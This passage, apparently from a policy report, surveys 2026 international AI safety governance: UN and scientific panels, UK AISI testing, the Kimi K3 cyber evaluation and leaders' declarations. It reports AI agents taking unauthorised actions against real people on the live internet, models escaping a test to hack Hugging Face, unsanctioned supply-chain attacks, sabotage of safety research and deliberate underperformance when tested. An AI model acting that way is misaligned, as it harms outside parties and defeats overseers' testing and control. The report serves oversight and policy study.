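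Some members worried about the tone of the wider debate. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said "investing in fear is not that helpful" at an event in New York on the day the brief came out. Bengio wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolation.

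### How the two bodies compare

Governments have less control over the International AI Safety Report and the UN's AI panel than over the UN's climate panel, where they review drafts and approve the summaries. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, when the AI panel was set up, developing countries wanted governments to have some say over its administration and more influence on nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, had negotiated for the developing countries.

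The drawback of independence is that no government has accepted the findings of either AI body as its own. A government that had approved a summary would find it awkward to dispute the science later. The International AI Safety Report also depends heavily on Britain. Its writers control the text, but the British government could close the secretariat if it lost interest. The UN panel is less vulnerable to one government's decision, but it needs donors, and its members' terms end in February 2029.

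Independence from companies is harder to secure. Oweke counts four UN panel members whose main job is at a large American technology firm, though the panel has only two Americans. The International AI Safety Report is better protected from company influence because companies comment on the draft from outside and the writers can ignore their comments.

The UN panel has been faster. Its brief appeared about two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, whereas the climate panel takes six to seven years over an assessment. Oweke warns that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel released this one before it had been edited. Speed is still worth a good deal here. The preliminary report cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over the year between two annual reports, that would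 be:

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times as long at the slower rate

2^(12/4) = 8 times as long at the faster rate

A finding about what AI cannot yet do is therefore likely to be out of date before the next annual report replaces it.

The UN panel is more inclusive than the International AI Safety Report. Eight of the panel's 40 members are from Africa, compared with three of the report's 32 nominees. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that Western states and companies dominate the field and push aside the priorities of poorer countries. The Tigrinya example would probably not have appeared in the report's 2026 edition, which narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work.

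Neither body has a right to see what developers have not published. Bengio and colleagues say that developers have incentives to withhold important information, and the UN panel's mandate covers only existing research. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* reports from the preliminary report that safety assurances still rest largely on what companies choose to disclose. Company reviewers may correct errors about their models in a draft, but they have no duty to volunteer an embarrassing test result. The Hugging Face brief is so detailed because OpenAI had disclosed the incident. In September UN Secretary-General António Guterres invited experts from AI companies and government testing institutes to take part in the panel's work, according to El Balad.

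### American and Chinese researchers in Singapore

The Singapore Consensus aims to agree on research priorities, a narrower goal than that of either report. Singapore's government brought researchers, companies and officials together in April 2025 and again in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second text, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Casper and Mindermann (2026) wrote it with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

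The contributors include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Researchers from Berkeley and from Tsinghua University in Beijing sat on the steering committee. Staff from the EU's AI Office, the British, Japanese and Korean institutes that test AI, and India's technology ministry also took part. All contributed as individuals, so the text does not commit their employers.

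The group sorted the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and preparing society for failures. The last became a separate category in 2026 because attempts to prevent harm had not been enough. The priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models that anyone can download, so that it is hard to train back in. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it.

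Casper and Mindermann explain that rivals could agree on this because research on managing risks often helps everyone and reveals little that is commercially or militarily sensitive. For the same reason, the Singapore Consensus is limited evidence that rivals could agree on harder questions. Huawei and OpenAI can agree that someone should study how to detect a deceptive model without either having to delay a product. The Singapore Consensus notes that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not help much without stronger incentives to use them.

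### Does consensus need Washington?

It helps to separate the American government from American researchers and companies.

| | Researchers | American companies | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Writers and senior advisers from American universities | Five of the largest developers reviewed the draft | Commented on earlier versions, then declined to back the report |
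| UN panel | Two American members | Employ four of the 40 members | Voted against the appointments |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | A lead writer and steering committee members from American universities | Staff of at least five developers contributed | No agency among the contributors |

All three went ahead without the US government, but the absence of American researchers and companies would have done far more damage. Phillips reports that US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 everywhere else. That is 55% of the total, and a panel with nobody from those institutions would know much less about how such models work.

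Washington's opposition was also mild. It withheld its name from one report and lost a vote on another, but it did nothing like imposing the tariffs in the worked example. The reports are vulnerable because they rely on companies' voluntary cooperation. If the White House pressed American developers to stop reviewing drafts or to keep their staff off international panels, the reports would continue, but they would be worse.

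The US government could also give both bodies the unpublished evidence they are missing, which the middle powers do not have, if it were willing to share it. According to eWeek, it has been negotiating with Google, xAI and Microsoft for access to models before release, and what it learns could provide that evidence.

Agreement among scientists is also less useful if the government of the country with the most frontier developers does not accept it. India showcased the International AI Safety Report at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but the report evidently did not change Kratsios's mind, since he dismissed policy built around speculative risks at the same summit. The Hugging Face brief may be harder to dismiss as speculative, because it describes something that happened to an American company.

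The agreement among the three reports is also weaker evidence of consensus than it appears, because many of the same people worked on them. Bengio chairs one of the bodies behind them, co-chairs another and sits on the steering committee of the third. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, two of the senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, are on the UN panel, and Casper wrote for both the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. The first two reports both use the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the problem that governments must act before they have enough evidence. The overlap saves time and avoids contradictions, but a sceptic could reasonably count the three as one school of thought.

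There is little sign that this work pulls middle powers toward China. Chinese experts take part in all three efforts, yet the UK runs the International AI Safety Report while belonging to the American-led Pax Silica. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) counts Britain's contacts with both Washington and Beijing as a strength. A government can nominate an expert to work alongside Chinese experts without changing its trade, chips or alliances.

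### Have the reports changed any decisions?

The clearest influence so far is on discussions rather than laws. Governments and companies used the UN panel's preliminary report at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. According to Chatham House, the meeting built on the report's description of fragmented rules, with over 40 types of governance instrument worldwide, and produced a proposal to link existing initiatives. Mila says the panel's next annual report will inform the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

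Twenty-two leaders called for controls on frontier models the day the September brief came out. They must have negotiated their text before then, so they were more likely responding to the same events as the brief than to the brief itself. Guterres endorsed the brief and welcomed the leaders' call, which gave both more attention but created no new duties.

The effect of reports that avoid recommendations is hard to trace. If a minister reads that tests have become less reliable and then gives a testing institute more money, the budget is unlikely to cite the report. Better evidence would be a law that adopts one of the report's definitions, or a regulator's order to a developer based on one of its findings. None of the three texts has a clear case of either.

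Part of the reason may be that no government has to respond to them. The EU's scientific panel is in a stronger position, because an alert from its experts can lead the Commission to put a model under the AI Act's stricter rules.

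## Testing frontier models: the UK AI Security Institute and its partner institutes

Scientific panels can assess only what developers disclose, whereas a testing institute can examine a model directly, sometimes before its public release, if it has access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on American companies to give it access voluntarily. In September 2026, news broke that the White House had asked two of them to hold back their new models, and in October it reportedly dropped the request.

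### What AISI does with a model

The British government set up AISI in 2023. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American institute's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's, which implies that AISI receives roughly $80 million a year. In May 2024, AISI reported that its technical team had grown to more than 30 researchers.

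AISI's pre-release tests cover areas including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. Developers let its staff switch off some of the filters that block dangerous requests, because those filters would hide what the model can do. The staff also test the filters, and in February 2026 they published an automated technique for getting past the best-defended systems. They also test whether models misbehave without being asked to, for example by sabotaging safety research.

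AISI continues to test models after their release. On 28 September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI also tests the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own agents.

All of this depends on voluntary agreements. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a voluntary collaboration. It signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. The companies benefit too, since outside experts may find weaknesses that their own staff missed.

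### How two governments tested Kimi K3

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own machines, by 27 July. The institutes released their results on 23 July, according to CAISI (2026), giving defenders a few days' notice.

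One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model starts with a flaw and must turn it into a working attack, and the test records which stages it reaches. At the most serious stage, an attacker can run any code on the target. The other test is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Attacking it involves 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts.

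| | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that the model exploited to run any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

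The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once somebody had given it access and directed it to attack. Real networks are often harder to attack than the simulated one used in the test, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers had also deliberately included a route for the attack.

Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With one success in ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45%. The average step reached is more informative because it reflects how far every attempt got.

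Once an open-weight model is public, AISI can test it without asking the developer or Washington. This would be useful if AISI lost access to closed models, but the warning would come late. AISI found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that could test only open models would therefore have to wait months after a closed model's release to learn what it could do.

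### The test that reached real people

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the tests within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had run one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

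Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters.

AISI's staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the agents did not have to escape from an isolated test, unlike the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means, which probably pushed the agents toward other methods. But agents also misbehaved in runs with sound instructions. AISI could not say for certain whether the agents knew their targets were real.

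AISI reacted quickly once it noticed the behaviour, but this had begun on 25 July and nobody was watching the runs live. It has since promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and it planned an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The incident supports opposite conclusions about foreign testers. AISI did its job by finding a dangerous behaviour and telling the public. But it also held versions of American models with fewer safeguards than the public ones, and briefly lost control of what they did. A developer or an American official could reasonably cite that as a reason to share less with foreign testers.

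### The international network

Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, launched the international network of institutes at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the eight middle powers, only India is not a member.

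After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the UK had taken over as coordinator. The American institute has also dropped "safety" from its name, so the network's new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay.

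The network mostly works on testing methods. A joint exercise published in July 2025 looked at how to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. Two institutes can get different results from the same model if their methods differ. AISI found, for example, that letting a model use more computing power during a test changes its measured ability. Unless institutes agree on such settings, officials in Tokyo cannot compare their results with London's.

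The members finished their first guidance document when they met in Seoul in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the document's topics, which include choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability. The guidance builds on a document from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, so the network would still be using partly American methods if the United States left.

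Members also wrote separate papers. France's institute advised testers with little money to first identify the decision a test will inform, then run light tests and go deeper only where those show a signal. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods but for withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard.

The UK has also made agreements with individual countries, including Australia in May 2026 and Germany in June. On 12 November it signed a statement with Norway, which is outside the network. AISI and AI Norway are to share best practice on testing and exchange knowledge about what advanced models can do. The two countries' cybersecurity authorities will handle cyber issues. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also covers computing, defence and research. It creates no legal obligations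 and does not mention giving Norway access to models. Norway can draw on British experience, but it would still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model itself.

### A weakened American institute

CAISI has agreements much like AISI's. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers can supply versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI plan.

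The US institute is struggling. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and AP found in November that there was still no permanent replacement. Former officials told AP that the White House had asked the institute to report informally to one of its offices. By August, Congress was asking why the institute had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

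CAISI is still working. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October it helped the company Scale AI publish a test of 600 chemistry questions, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes. It and two American security agencies also issued voluntary practices for handling AI incidents. But if it keeps its findings on individual models private, other countries will rely even more on AISI's published results.

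### How Washington interrupted British testing

In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The same month, Washington temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's latest models.

By September AISI's access had narrowed. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Then Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry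 de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some leading models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

The news was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who was at the UN that week promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety. But on 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that these models included Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

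When Washington declined to back the International AI Safety Report, the writers could carry on without it. In this case, Washington asked companies to withhold access to models, which AISI could not replace. News reports describe a request rather than a legal order, but Anthropic appears to have complied. Testing resumed after Washington changed its position, and Britain had not shown that it could test the models without American consent.

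### Britain's plans for incident reporting

In his speech on 12 October, Narayan also said the government would look at amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says the government is considering how to make reporting of serious incidents mandatory. Including near misses would go further than the EU's or California's rules.

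The plans were still vague. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that they contained no new power, timetable or duty on developers. She added that the duty to report might fall only on victims, such as hospitals and utilities, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A hospital that reports an agent breaking into its systems cannot also report what the developer saw during training or a test that nearly went wrong.

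The United States had moved first, at least in words, when Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Britain could therefore require reports without contradicting American policy, as long as it did not ask for much more.

In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps to fill. They include the lack of mandatory incident reporting, of legal powers to get access to models and of a power to stop dangerous ones.

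### What would be left without Washington

AISI's dependence on the United States varies with what it is testing.

| What testers need | Who can withhold it | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models before release | The developer, or Washington by putting pressure on it | Test the public version later, if the developer sells it in their country |
| Models with filters switched off | The developer | Test with filters on, which may hide dangerous abilities |
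| Secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks | Their own security agencies and foreign allies | Use public knowledge and whatever their own government knows |
| Open-weight models | Nobody, once the weights are public | Test them fully |

Classified information matters most when testing for the worst risks. To judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon would work, a tester has to know the right answer, and governments give that information only to people with security clearances. Britain has its own nuclear weapons and intelligence agencies, so it could probably continue some of this testing if the United States stopped sharing classified information. Singapore would find this much harder. Clearance rules also limit what AISI can pass on to partners.

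EU law could replace some of the goodwill that voluntary testing depends on, because a developer that refuses the AI Office access risks a fine. The law would help less with a model like Mythos 5.1 if its developer offered it only to American organisations. AISI's voluntary agreements can provide access earlier than EU law can, but the law is harder for a company to ignore when the US government objects.

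None of this has pushed the UK toward China. Its most prominent joint test of 2026 was with the US government, on a Chinese model. Because the UK relies on American access, it has a reason to stay close to the US, and probably also to avoid rules that the US government would dislike.

### Do institutes without powers only observe?

Schwab and colleagues found that middle powers dealing directly with models mostly build the capacity to observe them and place no duties on developers. AISI fits this description. It could publish its findings about GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulations, but could not order OpenAI to retrain or withdraw the model.

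A reply comes from Hodes, who, in a 2026 account cited by Schwab and colleagues, expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared assessments, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. For example, an insurer or a bank might refuse to use a model that had not passed a recognised test, even if no law required the test.

This could happen most directly in the EU. The AI Act leaves open how much testing is enough, and the EU belongs to the network, so the AI Office could judge developers' tests against the network's guidance. The guidance would then influence decisions that can lead to fines, even though it is not binding. The guidance dates only from July 2026, so it is too early to know whether regulators will use it this way.

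Hodes's argument is convincing for testing methods but weaker for limits on risk. Testers can agree on how to measure the average step that Kimi K3 reaches in a simulated attack without agreeing on which step makes a model too dangerous to release. In October Narayan told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but he had no power to stop a company that disagreed.

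## Leaders' declarations from Paris, New Delhi and New York

AISI cannot stop a developer from releasing a model, but national leaders could ask their parliaments for that power. So far, leaders have mostly issued declarations. The three main ones, all non-binding, came from AI summits in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi a year later, and from the UN General Assembly in New York in September 2026.

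### Paris turns from safety to "action"

The summits initially focused on safety. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a text about AI's capabilities and risks, according to mitk.am's *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026). Governments and AI companies then agreed to use the Paris summit to define "red lines", the levels of risk at which countries would have to act together, according to TVC News.

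France called the meeting the AI Action Summit, and by "action" it meant getting people and businesses to adopt AI, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. Malay Mail's *AI safety takes spotlight at Paris summit* (2025) reports that France wanted governments and companies to support global governance and make commitments on sustainability, without binding rules. President Emmanuel Macron's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, did not want to spend the summit "talking only about the risks". Macron, who was also competing for investment, told technology firms to choose France and Europe over the United States and Britain.

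The Paris summit produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Its priorities include wider access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, good jobs and less concentrated markets. It launched a platform for AI projects in the public interest and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use. It did not set any red lines.

Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. Downing Street said it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security, according to The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. Downing Street denied following the United States, which had also refused. The Americans gave no clear reason, NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris* reports, though other reports said they disliked the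 words "sustainable and inclusive". Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, and warned other countries against working on AI with authoritarian governments.

The British explanation is plausible. The statement contains very little about security, Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", and Britain signed separate commitments there on sustainability and cybersecurity. But mitk.am, which translated a London news report into Armenian, notes that Britain has tended to follow the United States in deciding whether to join such agreements. Either way, France had given up binding rules and red lines, and the United States still did not sign.

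### New Delhi gets the American signature

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one. A preview in ECFR's *Capability club* described it as the first in the global south, with a special focus on spreading AI's benefits to every region. India also wanted investment. *The AI Governance Void* (2026), from the digital rights group Global Partners Digital, criticized how close the hosts seemed to the companies they were courting.

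The United States signed the New Delhi declaration at the same summit where Kratsios totally rejected global governance of AI. American officials evidently saw nothing in the declaration that amounted to global governance. Their signature is therefore hard to count as a change of policy, although it kept the United States in the summit process.

Global Partners Digital also thought the summit tried to cover too much. The programme included almost every AI topic, and the discussions were too fragmented for anyone to build a broad coalition around a workable agenda. This criticism was mainly of the event, not the declaration's wording, but it also applies to a text that dozens of governments can sign.

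India's priorities are easy to defend, because a country whose hospitals and schools cannot get good AI in their own languages has more urgent problems than how Californian companies test their next models. But solving those problems takes money, computing power and data, which a declaration does not provide.

Global Partners Digital suggested a narrower agenda for the following two years: red lines for certain AI abilities and uses, guidelines on transparency, and standard ways to report incidents. Some governments also used the summit to find partners. The *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) came out of a meeting between the two countries' ministers alongside the summit. Seven months later, Canada signed a Norwegian text that covered all three of Global Partners Digital's suggestions in some form.

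### The Nordic call for control of frontier models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. It is about a page long and makes three demands:

1. **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
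2. **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. **UN member states** should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" for frontier AI.

Støre said that warnings from people at AI companies had prompted the initiative, according to Anews. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists some of that month's warnings. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said on 8 September that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the company, put the chance of this above 10%. Days later Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development, which the Nordic text does not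 call for.

News reports overstated the call when they described it as a demand for binding measures. The word "mandatory" appears only in the demand addressed to companies, and the text does not say who would impose the requirement. A company that makes a test mandatory for itself can also drop it. A government could make testing a legal duty, but the second demand asks governments only for standards, transparency and access to expertise.

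The first list had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. (Some reports counted 21 countries, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.) The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Australia, Spain, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Of the eight middle powers, only Canada, Singapore and the EU (through Commission President Ursula von der Leyen) took part. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders.

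Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India were not on that list, nor were the United States and China. Von der Leyen's signature did not commit France, although France is in the EU.

Signing required almost nothing new of the EU, since its AI Act already requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk and report serious incidents. Canada and Singapore have no such law, so they would need new measures at home to meet the call. When reporters asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether the country was leading internationally, he pointed to its domestic bills, including proposed rules for chatbots, and to a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, took this to mean that Canada was not leading. That may be a little harsh, since Solomon had called a meeting of like-minded ministers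 five days earlier, and Carney had been talking to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

The third demand, the most ambitious, is for an institution that would set standards, make it possible to verify that developers or governments follow them, and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons.

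The comparison works best for standards, which experts can write without having any power over developers. The testing institutes' network has already begun writing them.

Verification is much harder. IAEA inspectors can measure and seal uranium, but a company can copy a model in minutes and run it in any large data centre. AI inspectors would probably have to monitor the computing power companies use for training, or test the models themselves. Both would require access to American and Chinese companies. The IAEA had American support from the beginning, since President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953. An agency of only the Nordic call's first signatories would have very little to inspect.

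The convening role needs less from Washington and Beijing, because governments can hold a meeting without them. But they would have to agree on when to meet. Suppose they chose the simulated network attack that AISI used in July, and decided to meet once a model could complete it in at least half of its attempts. One of the two best models succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. This looks like a clear pass, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is:

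26% to 88%

The governments could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. Even 60 successes in 100 attempts would leave a confidence interval of about 50% to 70% for its true success rate. They would also have to fix how much computing power the model may use during the test, because AISI found that this changes the result. A model that detects it is being tested might also deliberately do badly.

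Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the Nordic call does not create an agency, set thresholds or make global testing compulsory. The call also leaves open who would pay, whether the institution could demand access to a model, and what governments would do after meeting. These gaps are normal for a first appeal. The governments that met in Ottawa in 1996 had no treaty text on landmines either, but they agreed to seek a binding treaty as soon as possible. The Nordic call only asks UN members to explore an institution.

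### Why Britain and others stayed out

Britain's absence was the most surprising, because AISI does the kind of testing that the call asks for. According to mitk.am, a person familiar with the government's thinking said it wanted more international cooperation but feared that signing formal agreements at this stage would alienate the White House. It had reason to worry, since news broke that same week that Washington was holding up AISI's access to new models. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, also saw a risk that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain out of the coordination if they could.

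This is the clearest case so far of American pressure changing what a middle power was willing to sign. The call would not have bound Britain, and Britain agreed with most of it. The White House apparently did not have to threaten anyone over the call, because Britain already depended on the United States for something more valuable.

Other governments' reasons are less clear, but most of the absent countries had just endorsed a text that takes the opposite approach. In early September, the United States hosted a technology meeting of the G20, a group of large economies, and got every member, including China and Russia, to endorse its "Carolina Principles". According to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, these non-binding guidelines urge governments to regulate AI sector by sector and to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it.

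Canada, Germany, Australia and the EU are also in the G20. Within weeks they had supported one text against new regulators and another in favour of exploring an international institution. The two positions could be compatible, because a body that sets standards and convenes governments is not necessarily a regulator. A simpler explanation for their support of both texts is that they gave up very little by signing either one.

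The Carolina Principles also make it harder to see the Nordic call as a step toward China, because China endorsed that American text but did not join the Nordic call. On 20 September, the day before the call, senior American and Chinese leaders promised further talks with each other on AI safety, but neither country had offered the call's signatories what they were asking for.

### Six governments and ten companies

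France soon joined such declarations after initially staying away. At a G7 summit in June, Macron urged the big democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and Altman asked for an "international forum" to draw up guardrails, according to SecurityWeek. On 9 November Macron convened about 50 participants, some in Paris and some by video, including the leaders of Britain, Canada and Japan, several AI executives and the US Treasury secretary. The meeting ended with the "Paris Call" for AI safety and security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the call in detail.

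Companies were among the signatories of this declaration. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the list that Canada released: the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, four civil society groups, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

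The developers promised to:

- tell the public what their models can do, where they fail and what risks they pose
- let qualified independent experts evaluate them
- build in ways to shut them down
- strengthen their own internal oversight

Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. The two sides also agreed to build a shared framework for evaluating models, using the work of the testing institutes' network, and to put non-sensitive results in a public repository with a standard format.

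These promises are more specific than anything in the Nordic call, and some are easy to check, such as whether the repository exists and contains comparable results by the end of 2027. But the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

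He is right about companies that want to break their promises, but the promises could still help with companies that mostly intend to keep them. AISI, for example, could point to OpenAI's and Anthropic's signatures the next time it asks for access. The signatures would not help if Washington told the companies to refuse, as it did in September.

The table compares how the eight middle powers treated the three texts of autumn 2026, going by the first lists of signatories.

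| | Carolina Principles | Nordic call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | No |
| France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | No | No |
| South Korea | Yes | No | No |
| Singapore | Not in the G20 | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | No | No |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | No |

Global News names Japan among the Paris Call's first supporters, but the Canadian list does not include it. After the meeting, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, and asked for more exchange between experts on how to assess risks. Her remarks fit Japan's preference for guidance over binding rules.

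The eight are not acting as a bloc. Only Canada supported all three declarations, and the one the United States wrote was the only one that most of the eight supported. South Korea and India supported only that one, even though South Korea has a law for the largest AI models and India hosted a summit.

The drop from 20 countries in September to six in November is less serious than it looks because Macron's meeting was much smaller. ABC Color lists the leaders of nine governments, including France's, as taking part, and six of those governments signed. Five of the six had already signed the Nordic call.

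### Britain's plan for the G20

Speaking at the UN hours after Trump, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would work toward a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and host its leaders in Manchester that November. AP's *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded* reports that Burnham wants rules on transparency and access to models, and hopes to persuade technology companies as well as governments to accept them.

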